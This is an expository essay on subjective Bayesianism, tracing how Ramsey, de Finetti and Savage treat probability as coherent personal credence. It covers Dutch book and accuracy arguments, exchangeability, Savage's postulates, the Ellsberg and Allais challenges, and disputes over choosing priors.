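# Subjective Bayesianism: de Finetti and Savage on coherent personal priors

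## Probability as one person's degree of belief

Subjective Bayesianism, or personalism, is the view that a probability is one person's degree of belief in a proposition. On this view, a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and change in a set way when evidence arrives, but rationality does not determine which beliefs the person starts with. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage developed the view between the late 1920s and the 1970s, and most arguments about it still go back to their writings.

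A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a woman looking at a used car has a credence of 0.1 that its gearbox is faulty. That is her prior, her probability before a given piece of evidence comes in. On the test drive she hears a grinding noise. She thinks a faulty gearbox would make such a noise with probability 0.8, and that a car with a sound one would make it with probability 0.2 (something else might be loose). The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, comes to 4. Bayes' rule then gives her credence in the fault H given the noise E:

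P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of the noise, counting both ways it could arise, is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Her posterior, which is her probability after taking the evidence into account, is therefore 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The calculation is quicker in odds, where she multiplies her starting odds of 1 to 9 by 4 to get 4 to 9.

Bayes' rule relates only credences that she holds at a single moment, including her credence in a fault on the supposition of a noise. Conditionalization is the further rule that when she learns E, and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. The two rules are easy to confuse, and moving from the first to the second requires a separate argument. Savage (1972) makes the move in one sentence of *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, where he interprets a conditional probability as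 the one the person would assign after making the observation.

The buyer's brother has seen the same advertisement and service record but is more suspicious, so he starts at 0.5. The same noise, with the same likelihood ratio, raises his probability to 0.8, and he and the buyer still disagree even though both have followed the rule exactly.

### Three views of what a probability is

If two people assign different probabilities to the same proposition, whether one of them must be wrong depends on what a probability is. Savage sorted the answers into three classes. On an objectivistic view, probability applies to repeatable events, such as tosses of a penny, and the only evidence about its size comes from observing repetitions. On a personalistic view, it measures a particular person's confidence in a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. On a necessary view, it measures how far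 one set of propositions logically confirms another, regardless of what anyone thinks. Savage added that personalists assume the individual is in some ways reasonable, but do not deny that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition.

An objectivist can say how often gearboxes of this make fail. But this particular gearbox is either faulty or not, so for an objectivist the probability that it is faulty can only be 1 or 0, if it means anything at all. Savage thought this a serious defect, because the buyer has to decide about this car and wants a probability for its gearbox. A necessary view allows her such a probability, but holds that she and her brother cannot both be right if theirs are different.

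Necessary views are closely related to what philosophers now call objective Bayesianism, the view that reason restricts priors beyond coherence, in the extreme case to one permitted prior for each body of evidence. Savage described a necessary view as an extreme personalistic one, with so many criteria of consistency that there is no room for individual judgment. He doubted that anyone would find those criteria but admitted he had no strong argument for this doubt. He insisted that, until someone found them, we should be prepared to find that reasoning does not bring people into full agreement.

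### Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage

Savage took his view of probability mainly from de Finetti, who reached it at about the same time as Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge. Gillies (2000) gives the dates in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read much of it to the university's Moral Sciences Club. He died in 1930, and the paper came out in 1931. De Finetti said he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he published first, in 1930. Ramsey died without knowing of de Finetti's work, and it was apparently only after 1937 that de Finetti read Ramsey's.

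Ramsey was arguing against a necessary view of probability. His Cambridge colleague John Maynard Keynes had written in 1921 that logical relations of probability hold between propositions and that people can perceive at least some of them. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive them and suspected nobody else did either, since people agree so little about which relation holds between any two propositions. Oddly, the cases where they do agree are complicated. Everyone gives a coin a probability of one half for heads, though nobody can state exactly what evidence that rests on. Yet nobody can say what relation joins "This is red" to "That is blue", although the logical relation between such simple propositions should be easy to perceive.

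If the logical relations are rejected, only belief remains, and Ramsey needed a way to measure it. He took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it. Intensity of feeling would not work as a measure, because people feel nothing in particular about the things they take most for granted. A bet is an action with numerical stakes and odds. Ramsey did not think it artificial to measure belief by betting, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that the train will run.

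De Finetti also began from bets. Savage found that a little unsatisfactory, since the method works only if the stakes are tiny or if each extra unit of money is worth as much to the person as the last. He started instead from a person's preferences among possible acts and derived probabilities from postulates about those preferences.

### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti's best-known sentence stands in capitals in the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, which the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles reprints with comments. "Probability does not exist," he wrote, and he put the belief that it does in the company of phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. The target is probability as something with an objective existence. As Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, explains the denial, no quantity attaches to an event as *its* probability.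 There are only people's degrees of belief and the constraint of coherence. (A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and so leaves no opening for a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable at the person's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens.)

All ordinary probabilistic reasoning still works on this view. For de Finetti, it requires only that someone be uncertain, whether about the future, a badly remembered past, or a calculation they could do but have not done. It does not matter whether the world is deterministic. A person guessing the digits in a table is in the same position whether the digits are random or are the 2001st to 3000th decimals of π. Savage was stricter. His idealised person makes no logical errors and so cannot be uncertain about a digit of π, although Savage noted that de Finetti was more hopeful about probabilities for mathematical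 conjectures.

In 2024 the statistician David Spiegelhalter ended an essay in *Nature* by suggesting that probability probably does not exist but that it is useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, objects that this turns probability into a convenient fiction, whereas de Finetti saw it as the logic of coherent belief. Costa seems right about the slogan. De Finetti had no need to pretend that objective probabilities exist, because he was talking about the credences people actually have.

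De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, uses betting prices to give a precise numerical meaning to a person's degree of belief. He imagines someone who prices a ticket at 30 lire, where the ticket pays 100 lire if some event occurs. The person's betting ratio for the event is 0.30. The person must be willing to buy or sell at that price, because he would name a low figure if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Gillies compares him to a share dealer who has to quote a price before learning whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

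On the usual reading, this betting procedure defines a degree of belief. That would make de Finetti an operationalist, someone who thinks a quantity's meaning is the procedure used to measure it. He encouraged this reading by writing that probability "ought to be operationally defined" and by citing Mach, Einstein and Bridgman as models. Gillies also describes the betting scheme as in accordance with operationalism. The reading faces a familiar difficulty, because people have opinions they would never bet on, and they bet for reasons other than their opinions.

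Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that by "operational definition" de Finetti meant only that the concept must come with a way of measuring it. The best evidence is that he worried that people do not value money in proportion to its amount, that they might not care enough about a small bet, and that facing a clever bookmaker gives them a reason to hide what they think. These problems could make the price an inaccurate measure of the belief, which would be impossible if the price were the belief.

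Later in life, de Finetti replaced the bookmaker with a scoring rule. In the simplest version, the person names a number p and receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone whose credence is c has an expected penalty of c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p², which is smallest when p = c, so the person does best by reporting their actual credence. Berkovitz finds no sign that de Finetti thought this better way of measuring credence changed the definition of probability.

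De Finetti's statements are hard to reconcile, and Berkovitz concedes that some of them favor the other reading. Still, the measurement reading makes more sense of what de Finetti did, and it fits his 1933 paper, where he already says that betting ratios "somehow measure the confidence level" a person feels. But as Berkovitz himself points out, people have never thought about most of the events on which someone might ask them to bet. In those cases they have no existing degree of belief for the bet to measure. The offer makes them form a rough opinion, and the price records it. Savage remarked that his postulates implied he could determine, to any accuracy, his probability that the next president would be a Democrat, and that he plainly could not.

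### A coin of unknown bias

Savage pointed out that for a strict personalist, no probability is unknown to the person who holds it, who finds it by questioning himself rather than by tossing a coin. This makes it hard to say what statisticians are estimating when they speak of the unknown probability that a coin lands heads. Yet everyone understands the phrase "a coin of unknown bias" and would learn something from tossing one.

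If a person regards the tosses of a coin as independent, earlier results don't change their credence in the next one. Someone who starts with a credence of one half in heads on each toss would still have that credence after a hundred heads in a row. Anyone who expects to learn from the coin therefore does not regard the tosses as independent, so de Finetti had to find a weaker judgment to replace independence.

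De Finetti used the idea of exchangeability, the judgment that the order of a series of outcomes makes no difference to its probability. For an exchangeable series of coin tosses, heads-heads-tails has the same probability as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because only the numbers of heads and tails matter. Exchangeability is a property of the person's credences, not of the coin.

De Finetti's representation theorem shows how much follows from that one judgment. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let the series go on without end. The person's credences about it are exchangeable if and only if there is a probability distribution M over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every particular sequence of n results with y heads in it,

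P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pʸ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʸ dM(p)

There is essentially only one such M for each set of credences. The integrand is the probability that the sequence would have if the tosses were independent with a fixed chance p of heads, and the integral averages this probability over the values of p, weighted by M. For example, if M puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.8, the probability of heads-heads-tails is ½(0.3² × 0.7) + ½(0.8² × 0.2), or about 0.096.

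So a person who judges the tosses exchangeable has the same credences about them as someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and spreads belief over its possible values according to M. The theorem does not require the coin to have such a bias. Savage shows how to translate a belief about the bias into credences about tosses. If a statistician does not know a coin's probability of heads but is sure that it is at most ½, her M has all its weight between 0 and ½. This is equivalent to having, for every n, a credence of at most 1/2ⁿ in n heads in a row, which concerns only the tosses. M also gives, approximately, the person's credences about the proportion of heads in a very long run.

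De Finetti's theorem guarantees that exchangeable draws can be represented as a mixture of independent draws, with the same chance of red on each draw, only if the series is infinite. If an urn holds one red and one black ball and both are drawn, the two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But no such mixture could rule out two reds and two blacks while allowing one of each.

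The shape of M determines how a person learns from the tosses. Three people each have a credence of one half in heads on the first toss, which then lands heads. The first person puts all the weight of M on p = ½, and still has a credence of one half in heads on the next toss. The second is sure that the coin always lands the same way and splits the weight equally between 0 and 1, so this person becomes certain that every later toss will land heads. The third spreads the weight evenly over the whole interval, and their credence in heads on the next toss rises to two thirds.

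For this even, or uniform, M the integral has a simple value. The probability of a particular sequence with y heads in n tosses is y!(n − y)!/(n + 1)!. With 7 heads in 10 tosses that is 1/1320, and the same sequence followed by one more head has probability 1/1980. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the credence in heads on the next toss:

(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 2/3, or about 0.67

With a uniform prior, the probability of success on the next trial after y successes in n trials is (y + 1)/(n + 2). This follows from conditionalization, which multiplies the weight on each value of p by the probability of the observed results given that value. After seven successes and three failures, that probability is p⁷(1 − p)³, so values near 0.7 gain weight relative to the rest.

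The theorem answers the objection, but it does not prove that there are no objective chances. Savage claimed only that talk of unknown probabilities poses no problem for a personalist, who can accept it as an abbreviation. Someone who thinks that a uranium atom has a real physical chance of decaying within the year can use the same formula and read M as credence about that chance. Ramsey, as Gillies notes, allowed a second, objective kind of probability for such cases, but de Finetti accepted only one kind. The theorem lets him do so without losing any of the statistics. Albanese adds that it reveals the assumption behind conclusions that look objective. That assumption is also a judgment, and it can be a bad one, for instance if the person tossing the coin is getting better at it.

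The theorem does not determine M either. A fourth person might have an M concentrated around one half, proportional to p⁴⁹(1 − p)⁴⁹, as might suit a coin straight from the bank. After the same 7 heads in 10 tosses, this person's credence in another head is 57/110, or about 0.52, against 0.67 for the person with the uniform M. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, their credences are much closer, at 0.68 and 0.70. Evidence cannot always bring people together in this way, because a value of p to which M gives no weight at the start never gains any. The statistician who was sure that p is at most one half will therefore never expect heads more than tails, however many heads turn up.

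## Why credences should be coherent: Dutch books and Savage's axioms

Personalists need a reason why anyone's credences should obey the laws of probability. One is the threat of a Dutch book, which Ramsey mentioned in passing and de Finetti made the basis of his theory.

Suppose that horses A and B are running in the same race, so they cannot both win. A man has a credence of 0.3 that A will win, 0.2 that B will win, and 0.6 that one or the other will. The last figure should be 0.5, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add. Each of the three propositions has a ticket that pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, and he will buy or sell any ticket at a price equal to his credence. A bookmaker sells him the ticket on "A or B" for 0.60 and buys the other two from him for 0.30 and 0.20, which leaves him down 0.10 before the race. He loses that 0.10 whatever the result,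 because if either horse wins, he collects 1 on the ticket he bought and pays 1 on one of those he sold, and if neither wins, no ticket pays.

If he had priced the "A or B" ticket below 0.50, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. The remaining laws are that a certain truth has probability 1 and that no probability is negative. A man who prices a ticket on a certain truth at 0.90 will sell it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. A man who sets a negative price on a ticket will pay someone to take it, and may then have to pay out on it as well. Together, these bets prove the Dutch book theorem: if prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.

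The theorem concerns prices, and it takes further premises to get from prices to beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the usual argument in roughly these steps:

1. Someone with credence q in a proposition should find a bet on it, or against it, acceptable at the price q.
2. If the person's credences break the laws of probability, some set of such bets loses money whatever happens.
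3. Credences that make a sure loss acceptable are irrational.
4. So a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability.

The argument gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability only if obeying them prevents a sure loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that it does. If a person's prices obey the laws, then every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero, calculated with those same probabilities. The expected gain of a package of bets is the sum of the separate expected gains, so it is also zero. A package that lost in every case would have an expected gain below zero, so no such package exists.

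This proof covers only a finite number of bets, and de Finetti required additivity only for finite lists of exclusive propositions. Most mathematicians also assume countable additivity, which extends the law to infinite lists. In a lottery that picks one whole number and favours none, any positive probability given equally to every number would add up to more than 1, so each number must have probability 0. Under countable additivity, the probability that some number comes up would then also be 0, although one certainly will. De Finetti and Savage did not want to forbid the opinion that all the numbers are equally likely. To exploit this opinion, a bookmaker would have to buy infinitely many tickets at a price of 0, and nobody can settle infinitely many bets. But without countable additivity, a person's probability for an event can lie outside the range of probabilities they would give it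 on learning which of infinitely many alternatives is true. In *On rereading Savage*, Pawitan and Lee (2021) consider this drawback serious.

### What is wrong with a sure loss

De Finetti himself doubted that people value money in proportion to its amount, as step 1 requires. Step 1 also assumes that people will accept together any bets they would accept singly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus. He might stake 2 dollars on either of two attractive bets but not on both, because losing both would leave him without the fare. The bookmaker at the race needs all three trades, so a person who judges them as a package can refuse them and avoid the sure loss without changing any credence. Keeping the stakes small helps only if people still take the bets seriously. One can instead state the bets in units of value to the person, but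 that requires a theory of how to measure such value.

The man at the race can also refuse to bet, and even if he bets, his incoherence alone does not guarantee a loss. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that a generous bookmaker could reverse the three trades and give him 0.10 whatever the outcome. If a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain seems an equally good reason to be incoherent. Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that people accept bets they think favourable as well as bets they think exactly fair. A coherent person can then accept a sure gain too, and only the incoherent person is open to the sure loss.

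Still, the risk of losing money may be tiny, so it can't be the main thing wrong with incoherence. Ramsey's remarks suggest a better diagnosis, which is that the man values the same thing differently depending on how the bookmaker describes it, whether or not he ever bets. The ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what the tickets on A and on B pay together, whoever wins, yet he values the first at 0.60 and the other two together at 0.50.

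This reading is much harder to resist, but it still assumes that the values of separate tickets add up. The philosopher Brian Hedden noticed that it also assumes something about credences, because a bet at price q has an expected gain of zero only if the person's credence that it will lose is 1 − q. Step 1 therefore presupposes part of what the argument was meant to prove. Some violations also don't look like double pricing. Someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may give it a credence of 0.5. That breaks the law about certain truths, but it seems more sensible than complete confidence when the person has so little evidence. The argument seems to avoid such problems in simple cases like the race, but for hard mathematics coherence is better thought of as an ideal that nobody reaches.

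### Plans for changing one's mind

None of this shows that people should conditionalize on new evidence, since someone could fail to do so and still be coherent both before and after the evidence arrives. David Lewis devised a betting argument for conditionalizing, which Paul Teller first reported in print in 1973.

A woman has a credence of 0.5 in E and of 0.6 in H given E. She plans to lower her credence in H to 0.4 if she learns E, and the bookmaker knows it. He first sells her a conditional ticket on H for 0.60. The ticket pays 1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and is refunded if E is false. (She could build this ticket from two ordinary bets, paying 0.30 for a ticket worth 1 if E and H are both true and 0.30 for a ticket worth 0.60 if E is false.) He also sells her, for 0.10, a ticket worth 0.20 if E is true. These prices are all fair by her credences.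 If E turns out true, he buys back the conditional ticket at 0.40, which is now her price for H.

| Transaction | E true | E false |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on H, bought at 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 (refund) |
| Conditional ticket sold back at 0.40 | +0.40 | no sale |
| Ticket worth 0.20 if E, bought at 0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 |

She loses 0.10 whether or not H is true. If she had planned to move above 0.6, the bookmaker would have taken the opposite side of each bet. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that someone who plans to conditionalize is safe from such schemes.

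The bookmaker needs to know her plan. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, he has to make the first trades before anyone learns whether E is true, and he cannot tell whether to buy or sell unless he knows how her credence will change. If she makes no plan, and settles on 0.4 only after learning E and thinking it over, he cannot exploit her this way. So the argument shows a fault in committing in advance to a rival rule, but not that she must conditionalize when the evidence arrives. It also assumes that she will learn either that E is true or that it is false. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that when the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookmaker can sometimes exploit people who do conditionalize.

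A foreseeable loss over time is not always a sign of irrationality either. David Christensen imagined a man who has just taken a drug that will convince him, in an hour, that he can fly. A bookmaker can profit from the gap between the man's credence now and his credence in an hour. Believing now that he can fly would close the gap, but it would not make him more rational.

### Accuracy in place of money

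Both betting arguments give practical reasons for coherence. A bribe can be a practical reason to believe something without being evidence for it, and avoiding a loss might be no different. De Finetti's later scoring rule, known to statisticians as the Brier score, leads to an argument without this weakness. The penalty for a set of credences is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its proposition (1 if true, 0 if false).

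Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Her score is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if it rains and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if it doesn't. A forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't. The coherent forecaster does better by 0.02 whether or not it rains, and both could work this out beforehand.

We can see why by plotting the two credences as a point. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), the truth if it rains, to (0, 1), the truth if it does not. For any point off this line, the nearest point on the line is closer to both ends. De Finetti proved the general result that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower Brier score in every possible outcome, and no coherent set has such a rival. The man at the race could replace his 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 with 4/15, 1/6 and 17/30 and improve his score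 by 1/300 whoever won.

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned this into an argument about belief. He treated the score as a measure of inaccuracy, so someone who cares only about the truth has a reason to avoid credences that are certain to be less accurate than some other set. He proposed conditions that any reasonable measure of inaccuracy should meet, instead of simply assuming the Brier score, and proved that incoherent credences have this flaw on every measure that meets those conditions.

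Much depends on those conditions. Suppose we add up the plain gaps instead of their squares. The incoherent forecaster then scores 0.8 in rain and 1.2 in dry weather, and no one can score lower in both cases, because any forecaster's two scores add up to 2. A good objection to the plain measure is that it rewards exaggeration, since someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 can expect the lowest penalty by announcing 1. But to calculate that expected penalty, we have to give her a credence of 0.3 in no rain, which assumes some of the coherence we are trying to justify. The accuracy argument doesn't rely on bets for money, but it needs a premise about how to measure distance from the truth.

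The woman's plan to move to 0.4 also does worse than conditionalizing when scored by squared gaps. Like Lewis's bets, this calculation evaluates her plan by her present credences. They give an expected penalty on H, if E is true, of 0.28 for moving to 0.4 and 0.24 for conditionalizing.

### Savage's seven postulates

Savage started from preferences among acts, which let him cover value as well as belief. In his best-known example, a man is finishing an omelet that his wife has begun. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. In one possible state of the world the sixth egg is good, and in the other it is rotten. The man's possible acts are to break it into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. The consequences are whatever may happen to him, such as a six-egg omelet, five good eggs ruined, or a five-egg omelet and a saucer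 to wash. Formally, an act is an assignment of a consequence to each state.

Probability enters through prizes. A man is holding a brown egg and a white egg. We offer him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good, and we promise to exchange both for good eggs in any event, so that he has only the dollar to think about. If he stakes it on the brown egg, then, by Savage's definition, it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good than that the white one is. Savage's postulates are requirements on preferences among acts. In plain words:

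| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The person can rank any two acts (ties allowed), and the rankings never run in a circle. |
| P2 | Where two acts have the same consequences, those states make no difference to which act the person prefers. |
| P3 | Knowing that some event is true does not change which of two consequences the person prefers. |
| P4 | Which of two events the person would stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. |
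| P5 | The person prefers at least one consequence to another. |
| P6 | If the person prefers one act to another, one can divide the states so finely that changing either act within a single part, to any consequence at all, does not upset the preference. |
| P7 | If every possible consequence of an act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, the person does not prefer the second act. The same holds with "good" changed to "bad" and the preference reversed. |

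P1 to P5 are enough to rank events as more or less probable, but not to give them numbers. P6 makes numbers possible by ensuring that there are always improbable enough events to compare them with. Suppose a person considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally probable. He would rather stake a prize on rain than on any 307 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on any 308 of them than on rain. His probability of rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30, and more tosses would narrow the range. P6 also excludes infinitely good or bad consequences. Savage observed that someone who considered death infinitely bad, as people sometimes say it is, would not risk crossing the street to greet a friend.

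P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Savage's representation theorem, in Pawitan and Lee's statement of it, is that a person's preferences satisfy all seven postulates if and only if there are a probability P over events and a bounded utility U over consequences such that, for any acts f and g,

f is not preferred to g exactly when ∫ U(f(s)) dP(s) ≤ ∫ U(g(s)) dP(s)

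The integrals are the expected utilities of the two acts. P is unique and finitely additive. U is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. The person need not calculate anything, or even know that these numbers exist.

This handles the case of the man with the bus fare, for whom losing 4 dollars can be far more than twice as bad as losing 2. But the case for coherence now rests on the postulates, and some of them are demanding. Pawitan and Lee mention that money may be worth more or less to a person depending on their health. Someone might then stake a prize on staying well simply because that is when they could enjoy it, and we would mistake the preference for a high credence. Savage's answer to such cases was to describe the consequences more fully. He would count a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence, rather than a new bathing suit, and the swim's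 value should not depend on where the picnic takes place. This answer requires some strange comparisons. Savage ranks consequences by comparing acts that produce the same consequence in every state, so the person must consider an act that provides the swim even if the picnic is nowhere near water.

### Ellsberg's urn

Savage called the idea behind P2 the sure-thing principle and thought that hardly any other decision rule was so readily accepted. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrats would, so he should buy it without waiting to find out. As Pawitan and Lee point out, the businessman compares only two acts, while P2 links the choice between one pair of acts to the choice between another pair. P2 also assumes that the choice someone would make if they knew an event was true does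 not depend on what the acts would have led to if it had been false.

In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. People bet on the color of one ball drawn from it, choosing first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
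| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. The bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so by P2 only their payoffs on red and black should matter, and those payoffs present the same choice in both pairs. No single probability assignment fits these preferences. Preferring I implies that red is more probable than black, while preferring IV implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red. No utility function can remove the conflict, because the only consequences are $100 and nothing. People seem to like I and IV because they know the chances of winning, which are one third and two thirds.

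Savage had already dealt with a similar challenge from the economist Maurice Allais. Given a choice between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, Savage took the certain money. Given a choice between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000, he preferred the chance at the larger prize. He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, and the other 11 offer the same two options in both choices. P2 therefore required him to reverse one of his preferences, but did not determine which. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, concluded that his second preference had been an error, and reversed it.

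Treating the urn the same way means setting yellow aside and asking only whether one would rather bet on red or on black. Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard, published a reply of this kind, and reported that people who had first broken the axioms obeyed them once he suggested another way of looking at the problem. A coin toss gives a further argument against Ellsberg's choosers. If you take I on heads and IV on tails, you have an even chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball. The same is true if you take II on heads and III on tails. Yet someone who prefers I to II and IV to III seems bound to prefer the first arrangement. I think this is awkward for Ellsberg's choosers but not decisive, because they can reply that preferring each part of an arrangement does not commit them to preferring the whole, which is the sort of inference they reject in P2. They can also avoid a Dutch book.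 The statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that people can do so while refusing to bet either way within a range of prices, which suits those who replace a single probability with a set.

Savage never published a proper reply. Ellsberg reported that Savage was among those who deliberately broke the axioms when tested in 1958, and Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found no denial of this even in Savage's private letters. This matters because Savage himself held that anyone who still has preferences against the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. The economist William Fellner wrote to him in 1962 that many very intelligent people kept such preferences after hearing both sides. Savage replied the next year that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain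 ways", but that he did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He trusted that he would recognize a better system if one came along.

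## Whether any coherent prior is reasonable: the dispute with objective Bayesians

Coherence permits some strange opinions. Suppose a man expects tails more strongly after every head. When he has seen h heads and t tails, his credence in heads on the next toss is (t + 1)/(h + t + 2). He starts at 1/2, drops to 1/3 after one head and to 1/4 after two, and after 7 heads in 10 tosses he is at 1/3, while someone with a uniform prior is at 2/3. Multiplying his credences toss by toss gives every sequence a probability, and for any number of tosses, the probabilities of all sequences of that length add up to 1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against him. He also always conditionalizes. He does not judge the tosses exchangeable, since he gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/8 and heads-tails-heads 1/6, but coherence does not require exchangeability.

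The same goes for less artificial evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, may coherently become either more or less confident that the next one will be black, depending on their prior.

Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, objects that de Finetti's kind of Bayesianism permits states of mind we would normally call "crazy", such as certainty that one particular sentence in his article rules the universe. Some subjectivists add the rule of regularity, which forbids assigning a probability of 0 to anything possible. Hájek points out that it is then rational to give this claim a probability of 0.999, but not 0. In his view, coherence is to credences as consistency is to ordinary beliefs, but the theory has no counterpart to truth.

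### What Savage and de Finetti claimed

Critics often fail to distinguish the claims that coherence restricts both a person's prior and their updating, that reason requires nothing more, and that all coherent priors are equally good.

Savage held that coherence restricts priors. He imagined someone who considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks four or five heads more probable than heads on the first two tosses. Six of the 32 sequences contain four or five heads and eight begin with two heads, so this person has to give up one of the opinions before tossing the coin. Savage would have kept the equal probabilities, but he admitted that his theory did not require that choice.

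He was much more tentative about whether reason requires anything else. He knew of no other universally acceptable criteria but promised to welcome any he had overlooked, and he warned that someone might at any time find another postulate that "clamors to be adjoined to the others".

De Finetti came to reject the claim that all coherent priors are equally good. In 1931 he wrote that we have no objective reason to call someone superstitious for believing that eclipses cause wars, as Elliot (2019) recounts in *On De Finetti's Philosophy of Probability*. In his later books, according to Berkovitz, he warned against thinking that a subjective choice needs no effort, and against avoiding that effort by applying a standard procedure. He told people to consider every aspect of a problem, allow for possibilities they might have missed, and look for the reasons behind other people's estimates. Elliot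 concludes that de Finetti saw coherence as necessary for rationality but not sufficient. Similarly, a valid argument can lead to the conclusion that the moon is made of cheese without this being a fault in logic.

This defence faces a dilemma. If reason requires careful judgment on all the evidence, it requires more than coherence and conditionalization, and de Finetti was not strictly a subjective Bayesian. If careful judgment is only good advice, the man who expects tails after heads can say that he took the advice and still expects tails. Berkovitz replies that there is no special problem about priors, because a prior is a judgment based on the information available when an inquiry starts. That is true of the prior someone brings to a particular coin, but the same question then arises about the opinions with which they interpreted the earlier information.

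Ramsey suggested judging habits of opinion by their results. If someone habitually infers that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, the best credence for them to have is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this standard, the man's habit has done badly with most coins. But he can apply the same reasoning to the habit itself and reply that, after so many failures, it is due for a success.

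### Rules for choosing a prior

Objective Bayesians look for rules that would exclude such a prior. The oldest is the principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal probabilities unless they have a reason to favour some. Savage illustrated it with three dice, which can land in 216 ways. If our information is symmetrical, any argument that 1-2-3 is more probable than 6-3-4 can be matched by an equally good argument for 6-3-4, so the two must be equally probable. He objected that gamblers' information is not so symmetrical, since they have experience of dice and of the people who make and handle them, including cheats.

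A harder case is an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. If we list the possible contents as two white, two black, or one of each, indifference gives one of each a probability of 1/3. If we list the colours of the first and second ball in order, there are four possibilities, and one of each has a probability of 1/2. Savage took this conflict as a reason to doubt that we can ever divide a person's knowledge neatly into what they know and what they know nothing about. He did not try to decide which answer was right.

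The two ways of counting also lead us to learn differently from evidence. Suppose we draw a ball and it is white. On the first count, the probability that the other ball is white rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and on the second it stays at 1/2. An objectivist can reply that the problem is incomplete, because we need to know how someone filled the urn. If they tossed a coin for each ball, the second count is right. But the principle was supposed to tell us what to think when we lack that kind of information.

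One might choose whichever count allows learning. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to make probability a branch of logic, at first preferred one particular rule that did so. But infinitely many rules allow learning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Carnap later accepted a whole range of them. Applied to a coin, they give a credence in heads, after y heads in n tosses, of

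(y + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where a larger λ means slower learning. Setting λ to 2 gives the same credences as the uniform prior, and setting it to 100 gives those of the person whose prior suited a coin straight from the bank. Symmetry between heads and tails does not settle which to use.

De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, made the more basic objection that a uniform prior is a definite opinion, not the absence of one. He remarked that not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees, and that zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

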